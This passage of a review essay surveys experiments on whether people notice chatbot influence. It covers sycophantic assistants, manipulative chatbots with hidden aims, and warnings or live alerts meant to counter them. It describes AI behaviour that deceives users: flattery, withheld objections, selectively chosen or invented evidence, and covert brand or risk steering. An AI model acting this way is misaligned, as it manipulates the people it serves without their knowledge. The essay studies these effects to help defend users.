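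The first experiment had 15 conditions, combining five models with three types of conversation. For each condition, the researchers compared the average reported learning with the measured influence on support for the petition. The correlation was 0.87, so the chatbot had generally moved opinions more in conditions where people said they had learned more. A second experiment, with eight persuasion strategies, found a correlation of 0.85. On average, people could also describe how a chatbot had tried to persuade them. For instance, those whose chatbot had instructions to stir their emotions tended to report an emotional experience.

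This is some of the best evidence that users' reports contain information about influence, but it doesn't show that individuals can tell whether a chatbot changed their minds. In the invented example below, each version of a chatbot changes the minds of half its users.

| Invented version | Influence on half the users | Influence on the rest | Learning that every user reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few facts | 4 | 0 | 40 |
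| Some facts | 12 | 0 | 55 |
| Many facts | 20 | 0 | 70 |

The three versions of the chatbot shift users' opinions by an average of 2, 6 and 10 points, and the amount users say they learned rises in step, so the correlation across versions is perfect. But within each version, users give the same answer whether or not their opinions changed. They have correctly noticed how many facts the chatbot provided, but not whether it changed their minds. A developer could use these reports to find the most persuasive version, but a user couldn't tell from her own report whether it had persuaded her.

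Averaging also removes a lot of random error. If individual reports are typically off by 30 points, some too high and others too low, the average of 400 would typically be off by 30 ÷ √400 = 1.5 points, which is accurate enough to rank conditions that differ by 10.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If all users understate an influence by the same amount, the averages will be too low, but the conditions will still be in the right order. If users understate it more in some conditions than in others, the order can be wrong too. In the book experiment, the labels made the promotion easier to see, so the labelled chatbot had the highest detection score even though the unlabelled one persuaded at least as many people.

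People can also report having learned things that aren't true. In the 2025 experiments on political opinions, 62 percent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were rated accurate in fact-checking when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent when it was given other instructions. A high average for reported learning could therefore mean that a chatbot is informative, or that it makes many confident claims.

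In the petition experiments, how much people said they had learned showed no clear relationship to how much the chatbots affected signing. Talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Across conditions, the correlation between reported learning and this increase was −0.15 in the first experiment and −0.16 in the second, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. With so few conditions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. In the second experiment, all eight strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, from 16 to 24 points, which left little variation that reported learning could have tracked.

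One possible reason the reports did not track signing is that the chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. Someone who has opposed nuclear weapons for years could sign only because of such a conversation, yet truthfully say that she learned nothing and that her opinion has not changed.

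## Experiments with assistants that agree with the user

A sycophantic chatbot can influence people without changing their opinions, by withholding an objection that would have changed them. Suppose a woman rates her support for a ban on cars at 70 out of 100 and asks an assistant for its view. An objection about disabled residents would have lowered her rating to 60, but the assistant tells her that her reasoning is excellent, and her rating stays at 70.

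| Invented example | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant raises the objection | 70 | 60 |
| The assistant agrees with her | 70 | 70 |
| She uses no assistant | 70 | 70 |

The agreeable assistant leaves her at 70, whereas the honest one would have left her at 60, so by that comparison it has influenced her by 10 points. She is right that her opinion hasn't changed, so neither a perfect memory nor a written record of her earlier opinion would reveal the influence. To detect it, she would have to think of the missing objection herself. Compared with using no assistant at all, the influence is zero, so how much this kind of sycophancy matters depends on where she would otherwise have taken her question.

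### Mistakes that nobody corrects

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. The rule was that the numbers were even. Of the people who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5 percent discovered it, compared with 5.9 percent of those who got their examples from an ordinary GPT chatbot. This chatbot had no instructions to be agreeable, but its effects were indistinguishable from those of a chatbot instructed to confirm the user's guess.

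Even a careful reasoner could be misled in this way. Suppose someone thinks the rule is equally likely to be "multiples of four" or "even numbers". Half of all even numbers are multiples of four, so if the rule is "even numbers", three random examples will all be multiples of four only one time in eight. If the rule is "multiples of four", this will happen every time. Three such examples should therefore raise her confidence in "multiples of four" from 50 percent to about 89 percent. But if the chatbot picked them because they fitted her guess, they would have appeared under either rule, and she should still be at 50 percent. Her only mistake is about how the chatbot chose its examples, so she could check her own thinking for a long time without finding anything wrong.

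In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic task, asking 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs in 10 to 15 minutes each. Students worked on one program with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them. On average, they achieved 49 percent of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5 percent with the sycophantic one, and the 5 percent could have been due to chance.

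The students also rated 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The corrective chatbot moved their wrong beliefs towards the truth, while the sycophantic one did not reliably change them. As with the woman who stays at 70, most of the harm was that wrong beliefs went uncorrected. The students' ratings of whether the chatbot had made them more confident in their ideas did not clearly differ between the two chatbots.

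In interviews afterwards, Bo and colleagues asked the students whether they had noticed any differences between the chatbots. Twelve had noticed none, five mentioned unrelated differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and only seven described something like sycophancy. On average, students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, although with 24 people the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

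The students did notice that their program had improved more with the corrective chatbot, and they rated it higher for suggesting alternatives. But some blamed themselves for the difference and did not trace it to the sycophantic chatbot's habit of agreeing. One student thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they asked uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open-ended questions.

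### Advice about personal conflicts

People who ask an assistant about a quarrel may never get a sign that the help was poor, whereas a student can see that a program still fails. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other users had judged all the posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average.

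The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being one of the posters and read a reply that defended or criticized their actions. They wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat their behaviour as justified or unjustified, whatever they had done.

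| Effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one (scale of 1 to 7) | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with replies in a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with replies credited to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

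People apologized or admitted fault in three quarters of the messages they wrote after a critical reply, compared with half of those they wrote after a sycophantic one.

These figures compare agreement with disapproval. Some of the difference may have come from critical replies making people feel guilty, and the researchers did not collect ratings before the advice to show where participants started. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They had found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which suggests that an assistant may be able to reassure someone without praising them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) has a design that would help here. Its studies compare a sycophantic AI with one that presents several perspectives without taking sides, and two of them add a third AI that challenges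 the user.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the first and third experiments, they also rated themselves 13 percent more likely to return to that source with similar questions.

Participants' trust in a reply did not always indicate how much it affected them. In the second experiment, they trusted a reply more if they believed a person had written it, but sycophancy affected their judgement about equally whether they credited the reply to a person or an AI. However, sycophantic replies had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. These people may have been less cautious, or they may have called the advice objective because it convinced them.

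Stanford's account of the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), reports that participants called the sycophantic and critical AIs objective at the same rate, which it interprets as a sign that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), explains that the rate is how often participants mentioned objectivity when describing the AI in their own words. Some praised the sycophantic AI as "fair" or as giving an "honest assessment".

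People did not see the sycophantic chatbot as less objective than the critical one, but in the live chats the critical one was not objective either, because it was instructed to condemn the user's behaviour in every case. People who can tell a slanted chatbot from a balanced one might still praise two chatbots with opposite slants for their fairness equally often. Comparing the sycophantic chatbot with a balanced one would be a better test.

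The models' style may also have hidden their agreement, since their replies rarely stated outright that the user was right. In one example from Stanford, a user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship, which a reader could easily take for analysis.

### Political conversations

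*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports three experiments on politics with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their views on gun control before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some talked to a version that affirmed their views, others to one that questioned their views, and others to one without special instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

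Conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with the disagreeable ones did the opposite. Sycophancy can therefore push people further in the direction they already lean, as well as keep them in place. Someone whose attitude rating on gun control goes from 70 to 75, and who goes from fairly sure to very sure, can truthfully say that she hasn't changed her mind, and she may never ask herself whether she has become too confident.

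Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had told both kinds of chatbot how to respond to the user's opinion. People may judge bias partly by whether a source reaches the conclusion they think is right. If someone is sure her view of gun control is correct, a chatbot that shares it will seem accurate to her. This fits Jakesch and colleagues' finding that users of a slanted writing assistant were worse at noticing the slant when they agreed with it. When the topic was a personal conflict, though, people called the agreeable and critical chatbots objective equally often. Perhaps people who ask whether they behaved badly are more prepared to hear that they did.

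Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. The first told it to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, the second left its normal behaviour unchanged, and the other two made it mildly or strongly sycophantic. They first tested how often each version ended up with the correct answer to a factual question after a simulated user had repeatedly pushed for a wrong one. Then 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policies: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics.

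| Version | Correct after pressure (test) | Opinion changed | Opinion became stronger | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| No added instructions | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The last three columns give shares of discussions, and "stronger" means further from the middle of the scale. People changed their ratings about equally often with every version. But without a control group, we can't tell how many of these changes the conversations caused.

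The equal totals may also hide a difference in direction. When people's opinions changed, they became stronger in about half of cases with the accurate version, compared with between two thirds and four fifths with the other three. Naveed and Fain present these shares only as descriptions, so the difference could be due to chance. Confidence fell more often with the accurate version than with the ordinary one, although the evidence for a difference across all four versions was weaker. If these patterns are real, the main effect of an agreeable assistant may be that people seldom become less sure of their opinions.

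Users rated agreement above accuracy. On a five-point scale, the accurate version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It also scored lower for satisfaction than each of the other versions, and lower for trust than the ordinary one. Users may have disliked being contradicted, or just the way the model contradicted them. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so they cannot separate the two effects.

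These ratings did not differ significantly between the ordinary version and the strongly sycophantic one, even though the latter gave up almost all its correct answers under pressure. Users had little chance to discover this weakness, because questions about a four-day week have no answer they could check. Each version also had only about 50 users, so the comparison could have missed a small difference. Still, anyone relying on these ratings would have rejected the most accurate version and had no reason to reject the least accurate one. Ratings of real conversations may show a different pattern, since people ask about things that matter to them.

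The harm from sycophancy also depends on the task. In a second experiment, 198 people wrote complaint emails and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. People who used the accurate version added more words than those who used the mildly sycophantic one, but the finished emails were about equally good in all four groups. The programming task differed in that students had specific misconceptions that needed correcting.

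### Recognizing flattery and recognizing its effect

People can recognize sycophancy when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had participants read a conversation between a chatbot and a user and rate the chatbot on statements such as "showed excessive flattery" and "questioned [the user's] assumptions". Some chatbots were told to agree and flatter, and others to challenge the user. On a scale from 1 to 5, 291 readers gave the flattering chatbots an average sycophancy score of 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70.

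That is a difference of 2.32 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of a sycophantic conversation would give a higher score than a randomly chosen reader of a challenging one about 95 percent of the time. In a second sample of 295 people, the difference was 1.57 standard deviations, which on the same assumption would lower that figure to about 87 percent.

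These readers had an easier task than the students with the faulty programs. They knew from the questions what to look for, and the two kinds of chatbot were designed to behave very differently. They were also reading someone else's conversation, whereas a user whose own plan is praised may believe the chatbot has recognized a good plan. Users judging their own conversations seem to do worse. In the live-alert experiment *AI Watchdog*, they flagged few of the sycophantic replies. No experiment has yet had users and outside readers rate the same conversations with the same questions, so it is not clear how much of the difference comes from being the person flattered.

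People can also know that chatbots flatter users and still not notice it as it happens. When Bo and colleagues asked the 24 students about chatbots in everyday life, 12 described answers that kept changing to agree with the user. Eight of those 12 had not mentioned sycophancy when they compared the two chatbots they had just used. One of the eight said of agreeable chatbots, "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude", but the same student blamed their own questions for poor results with the sycophantic chatbot.

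A user who notices the flattery may still misjudge its effect on her. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on the study of personal conflicts, told Stanford that users know models flatter them but do not know that this makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". This is plausible, but his team does not describe asking participants how much the AI had changed their view of the conflict. The experiments provide stronger evidence that the AI affected people's judgement than that people were unaware of the effect.

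People may also be wary of a chatbot's fawning but not of its uncritical agreement. Rehani and colleagues found that sycophancy had three parts: obsequiousness (fawning and eagerness to please), excitement, and uncritical agreement. Readers trusted a chatbot more when it seemed excited and less when it seemed obsequious. How uncritically it agreed had almost no relationship with trust. A chatbot that doesn't fawn could therefore agree with everything a user says without losing the user's trust.

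*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) reports an experiment that varied whether a chatbot adapted its position to the user's and whether it paid compliments. Some participants took the change of position as genuine support for their ideas, especially when the chatbot's tone was neutral. One thought it "totally fine" for an AI to adjust if the user had "credible and valid arguments". Others noticed that the chatbot always agreed and found it less credible.

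The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues separated two parts of sycophancy by having some chatbots supply facts and others only validate the user. One-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in how extreme and certain people's views became, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. If this holds more widely, a user who has learned to discount compliments will still be susceptible to the one-sided facts that strengthen her opinion. She may also correctly remember the conversation as informative, even though all the facts supported the same side.

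An experiment with spoken conversations also suggests that how a conversation feels can differ from its effect on people's opinions. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people in Britain to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Most then discussed this with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views.

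| Position the chatbot was told to hold | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" |
| None | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |

Participants' average ratings of how persuasive the chatbot had been did not differ reliably between the three versions, even though one had shifted opinions more than twice as far as the others.

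The researchers also had another model judge whether each conversation was sycophantic, meaning that the chatbot reinforced the user's opinion without any real challenge. People who had sycophantic conversations felt they agreed more with the chatbot, reported more positive feelings and found it more persuasive, but their opinions did not shift measurably more or less than other people's.

This is weak evidence that sycophancy does not change opinions. About nine in ten of the 452 conversations were sycophantic, which left only around 40 for comparison. The margin of error was about plus or minus half a point, more than the shift that two of the three chatbots produced. The researchers also did not assign sycophancy at random, so the conversations may have differed in other ways, such as how firmly people defended their views. The evidence that sycophancy improved people's impressions has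 the same limitation, but those differences were much larger than their margins of error.

Some people eventually recognize the effect on themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects accounts from ChatGPT users, including people who realized that their confidence in their work was based on flattery. They lost motivation and began to doubt the quality of their work. These accounts can't show how common such recognition is, because people who never noticed the effect could not have reported it.

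### From the third-person effect to sycophancy

In surveys, people say that advertising and news affect others more than themselves. To conclude from this that they will also fail to see how sycophantic assistants affect them, one has to assume that the gap comes from people underrating the effect on themselves, and that agreement influences people the way advertising and news do. Douglas and Sutton's experiments support the first assumption, at least for short persuasive texts. The second is much less certain.

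People may have trouble noticing the influence of an assistant that agrees with them. If a user already supports a car ban, for example, her reasons for supporting it will not feel foreign after the conversation, because she held many of them beforehand. She also won't remember resisting the assistant's view, as someone who was talked into a new position might.

When sycophancy makes people more certain, the memory error in the older experiments should also hide that influence from them, because they will tend to think they were always this sure. The error doesn't affect the woman who stays at 70, because she has no change to remember.

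People may also want to seem independent. They tend to think messages influence others more than themselves, and this gap is largest when being influenced seems bad. Few people would be proud of holding an opinion because a machine praised them for it. Sycophancy could also widen the gap. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people more inclined to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence. People who come to think they are unusually intelligent may also think they are unusually hard to fool, although the researchers did not test this.

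There is also good reason to doubt the comparison. Unlike an advertisement, agreement may not feel like a message, because it contains no position that the user didn't already hold. A user who is asked how much the assistant influenced her may answer "not at all", and may say the same about other people who got the same reply. She would then show no third-person effect, even though she had failed to detect any of the influence.

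Users may also welcome the influence. Some participants in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* felt more confident when the chatbot came to agree with them, and a user might gladly say that an assistant gave her the courage to confront her landlord. People usually report more influence on others than on themselves, but this gap shrinks and sometimes reverses for influences they are happy to admit. Such a user might report that the assistant influences her more than it influences others, and might even exaggerate its effect on her.

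None of these experiments tests the argument directly. The researchers asked users about trust, bias, helpfulness or persuasiveness, and some compared the answers with changes in belief or performance. To test the argument, they would also have to ask users how much a sycophantic assistant had influenced them and how much it had influenced others, and compare both answers with the measured influence. In their survey about ChatGPT, Chung and colleagues asked people about its influence on themselves and on others, but they asked about positive influence in general and did not measure the actual influence.

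A direct test could randomly assign people to talk to a sycophantic assistant or a balanced one. People who talked to the sycophantic assistant would then estimate how different their own opinion would have been after a balanced conversation, and make the same estimate for other participants. In the invented results below, the measured influence averages 10 points.

| Invented result | Estimate for oneself | Estimate for others | Gap |
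|---|---|---|---|
| Users underrate the effect on themselves | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Users overrate the effect on others | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Users do not see agreement as an influence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Users welcome the influence and exaggerate it | 12 | 7 | −5 |

The first and second results have the same gap, but only the first would confirm the argument. Users are most mistaken about themselves in the third, which has no gap.

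## Experiments with warnings and live alerts

If people often miss an assistant's influence, a warning or an alert might help. It could make them better at spotting a manipulative message, more likely to report afterwards that the assistant was manipulative, or less influenced. These effects don't always occur together. Someone may recognize a compliment as flattery and still take the advice that follows. Another person may reject the advice after a prompt to think again, without deciding that the assistant was manipulating her.

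### A watchdog beside the chat

*AI Watchdog* reports an experiment that measured all three outcomes. In it, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation about social media. The researchers had scripted 10 of the chatbot's 28 messages to be manipulative. These messages flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed human memories, slipped in topics the user hadn't raised, or encouraged harmful choices. Each one led to a decision. For example, the chatbot described one hotel warmly and another in a single plain sentence, although the first cost more and had lower ratings.

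Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative. Some had no other help, others read a briefing about the five tactics beforehand, and the rest had an animated dog beside the chat. When a separate model detected a tactic, the dog barked, named the tactic and asked a question to make the participant reflect.

| Help | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered suggestions accepted |
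|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, then writing a manipulative message | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alerts that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Four in five participants flagged none of the manipulative messages, and the median flagging rate was 0 percent in every group. When participants later rated how present manipulation had been on a scale from 1 to 7, the groups' averages ranged only from 3.12 to 3.55. Yet people with dismissible alerts accepted far fewer of the steered suggestions than people with no help. Of those with alerts, 13 percent chose the worse hotel, compared with 50 percent of those with no help.

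The low flagging rates in the alert groups are hard to interpret, because someone who has just seen the dog name a tactic has little reason to flag it again. More surprisingly, people with dismissible alerts gave the lowest average awareness rating, even though the dog had alerted each of them about 13 times. They may have thought that many of the alerts were wrong. With only 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed moderate differences, and it can't show which kind of help works best. Only the dismissible alerts differed reliably from no help, but they didn't differ reliably from the other kinds of help.

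Participants flagged 4.0 percent of the flattering messages and accepted 77.0 percent of the suggestions that came with them, the highest acceptance rate for any tactic. The researchers see this as a sign that flattery strongly influenced choices without people recognizing it. But the experiment measured the influence of the alerts. Nobody received the same suggestions without the flattery, and most people might have accepted them anyway.

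### Labels that name the tactic and the aim

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested much more detailed help. The researchers had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice, and gave the chatbot a harmful hidden aim, such as encouraging high-risk decisions when someone asked about managing money. After the chatbot's third reply, a message interrupted about half of the participants to warn them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they saw a small tag on each manipulative reply. Clicking the tag highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might work on the reader and what hidden aim it might serve.

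Without the labels, people moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. With the labels, they moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less. They also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 out of 7, compared with 4.30) and trusted the chatbot's intentions less. Awareness and resistance did go together in this experiment, but the participants believed an interface that pointed out the manipulation rather than detecting it themselves.

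Even then, participants challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6 percent of their messages. They disputed its advice in 28.4 percent and simply continued the conversation in 40.5 percent. Their confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points, as it did without the labels.

The comparison between the groups is sound, but the 78 percent figure may overstate or understate how much manipulation the labels prevented. Neither group had an honest adviser, which might also have moved people by a few points. Participants who kept seeing the word "manipulation" may have guessed that the researchers hoped they would resist.

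A larger reservation is that the labels came from the chatbot's own plan. Before each reply, the chatbot chose a tactic and an aim, which the interface displayed. A company selling a protective tool for someone else's assistant would have to infer both from the text. When the researchers tried this with a language model, its agreement with two human annotators was between 0.010 and 0.106, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (0.352 to 0.486), so the right labels were not obvious to people either.

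The detector in the watchdog experiment did better, agreeing with the script on about 80 percent of messages. But a detector that never raised an alert would have agreed on 64 percent, since 18 of the 28 messages were not meant to be manipulative. The 78 percent reduction therefore shows what accurate labels could achieve, and existing detectors may not be accurate enough to provide them.

### Warnings and training

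General warnings don't require a detector, and they can reduce political persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with chatbots that were trying to change their views. Some participants first read a warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may emphasize one side of an issue. Across two experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent, with an uncertainty range of 37 to 60 percent. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would take had no clear additional benefit.

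The chatbots usually argued against a participant's starting side, so some of the change was probably the same statistical drift towards milder answers as in Wolfe and Williams's experiments. A warning could not have prevented that drift, so the warnings may have blocked more than 48 percent of the persuasion itself. In absolute terms, though, the benefit was only about two points out of 100.

Warnings about sycophancy have had less success. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot treated their behaviour as justified. Participants saw either no banner above the chat or one of three. The first said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also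 mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect. The two sycophancy banners reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their belief in its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither reliably changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The sycophancy banners lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity. Given the margins of error, the true reductions in that belief could be as large as about 0.2. The result for repairing the relationship is clearer, since the strongest banner had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite an experiment on political discussions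 in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophancy causes.

Training might help people more than a banner does. In 1961, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that weakened arguments could prepare people to resist stronger ones, as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes how later researchers applied this idea to misinformation, showing about 5.4 million YouTube users short videos about manipulation techniques.

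Here too, people can get better at recognizing a technique without getting better at judging content. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 7,286 people in which training about emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it. They became better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. The briefings in the watchdog experiment, a form of inoculation, followed a similar pattern. The briefed groups flagged the most messages but did not accept reliably fewer suggestions than people with no help.

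Training people can also change what the assistant says. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items in imaginary survival situations, first alone and then with GPT-4o. Halfway through, everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. Some then learned specific ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of their questions and asking for criticism, while others learned general tips for writing prompts.

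After the specific training, the assistant was less likely to repeat a user's wrong item at the same rank. But it included users' wrong items about as often as before, and the users' final rankings were no better than those of the other group. The sample was small, so a modest benefit is still possible. An advantage of the approach is that users do not need to notice an influence to reduce it.

### A perfect reasoner who can still be misled

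Perhaps warnings about sycophancy fail because people reason badly. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this idea with a mathematical model. Their imaginary user updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are, and starts out 50 percent sure. Each conversation has 100 rounds, and each round has four steps:

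1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side as often as she believes it. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. When it is impartial, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. When it is sycophantic, it gives whichever report would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent one.
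4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

Suppose a user says that vaccines are dangerous, and a chatbot responds by reporting a severe allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot would report this 60 percent of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 40 percent of the time if they were not. If she believes the chatbot is impartial, she should go from 50 to 60 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous. Once alarming reports outnumber reassuring ones by 12, she should be over 99 percent sure. But a sycophantic chatbot that can invent evidence would give her alarming reports whether or not vaccines were dangerous, so its reports should not change her belief.

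When a chatbot is always sycophantic, half of the simulated users become 99 percent sure of a falsehood, compared with fewer than 1 percent when it is impartial. This result depends on the users assuming that the chatbot chose what to report without regard to what they had said. People in the number-guessing experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* could make the same mistake about the examples they received.

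Banning invented evidence helps but does not solve the problem. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a truthful sycophant can report an alarming headline if either of the two headlines is alarming. This has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40 percent for a headline picked at random, so most of the true headlines she hears will support her fear.

Chandra and colleagues then warned the user how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports. They didn't tell her how often this one was sycophantic, so she estimated that during the conversation. The warning removed most of her risk of false certainty. According to PPC Land, a site that covers online advertising, the chart of false certainty among informed users goes up only to 1.5 percent, compared with 60 percent for uninformed users.

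Sycophancy still raised the rate when the chatbot used it in 10 to 50 percent of rounds. Above 50 percent, the pattern became easier to notice and the rate fell. When the chatbot could report only true evidence, the rate kept rising as the chatbot became more sycophantic, probably because selected facts show fewer signs of sycophancy than invented ones.

These remaining errors stem from a different assumption, that the informed user has no doctor or library to consult. She has to judge the chatbot's reliability from the same replies she is using to learn about vaccines. If it keeps agreeing with her, it may be sycophantic, or she may be right.

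Some false certainty is also unavoidable, since even a perfect reasoner who is 99 percent sure should be wrong about one time in 100. In this model, sycophancy can raise the informed user's chance of becoming 99 percent sure of the falsehood, but probability theory limits that chance to 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues stress that small increases still matter at scale, because 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million people.

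Warnings are therefore far more useful in the model than the banners turned out to be. This may be partly because the ideal user knows exactly how often honest evidence would support each side, so she can tell when the chatbot agrees with her too often. A real user who asks about a quarrel doesn't know that rate. She may also not want to discount the agreement. In the online discussions collected in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, positive feelings about ChatGPT's sycophancy were about as common as serious concerns.

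### Why the results differ

Whether a warning helps may depend largely on whether people have an earlier opinion to return to. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the chatbot mostly argued against what participants already thought. Someone who distrusts its arguments can ignore them and keep her old view without working out which ones were misleading. A sycophantic chatbot, by contrast, supports the user's existing view. If she ignores its praise for how she handled a quarrel, she still has her own reasons for thinking she was right, and the warning does not supply the objection the chatbot left out.

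This would also help explain why "Sponsored" labels did little to help people choosing a book, who had no earlier choice to go back to. It fits less well with the autocomplete experiments, in which warnings failed even though many participants had given their opinions weeks before. The suggestions in those experiments became part of people's own essays, which may have made the suggestions harder to set aside than a chatbot's arguments.

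Ibrahim and colleagues suggest other reasons their banners failed. The banners did not change how much people felt understood and cared for, and those feelings may be part of how sycophancy works. People may also have believed the warning but thought it applied to other users, as the third-person effect would predict.

Live alerts avoid some of these problems, because they concern a particular message and arrive before the user acts on it. The user only has to reconsider a single suggestion, and can do so without being convinced that the chatbot is manipulative. The labels in the DISARM experiment also described what the chatbot was trying to make people believe. But that experiment tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so any one of them could have produced most of the effect.

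### The cost of needless distrust

A warning can reduce an assistant's influence by making people more discerning or by making them ignore more of what it says. Ignoring more can be harmful. For example, a warning about political bias made ChatGPT less effective at correcting people's economic misconceptions.

Orchinik and Rand found that their warnings lowered general trust in AI by less than one point out of 100, a drop that could be due to chance. However, someone can keep trusting AI in general and still dismiss accurate information in a particular conversation. Their chatbots were always trying to persuade, so the experiments can't show how the warning would affect people's responses to an honest one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person experiment on reasoning and estimation problems. Measures that made advice harder to use changed how much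 people relied on it but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

The watchdog experiment leaves the same question open, because the fall from 71.7 to 53.7 percent covers only the steered suggestions. People may have become warier of ordinary suggestions too, especially since roughly a third of the alerts were false in the group with dismissible alerts. In that group, the detector caught about 8.7 of the 10 scripted messages and raised about 4.1 alerts on the other 18.

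The share of alerts that are false would be much higher if manipulation were rarer. If 5 of every 100 messages were manipulative, the detector would raise about 4 correct alerts and 21 false ones at the same error rates. Users who trusted the alerts would mostly be rejecting ordinary advice, so it would be sensible to learn to ignore them.

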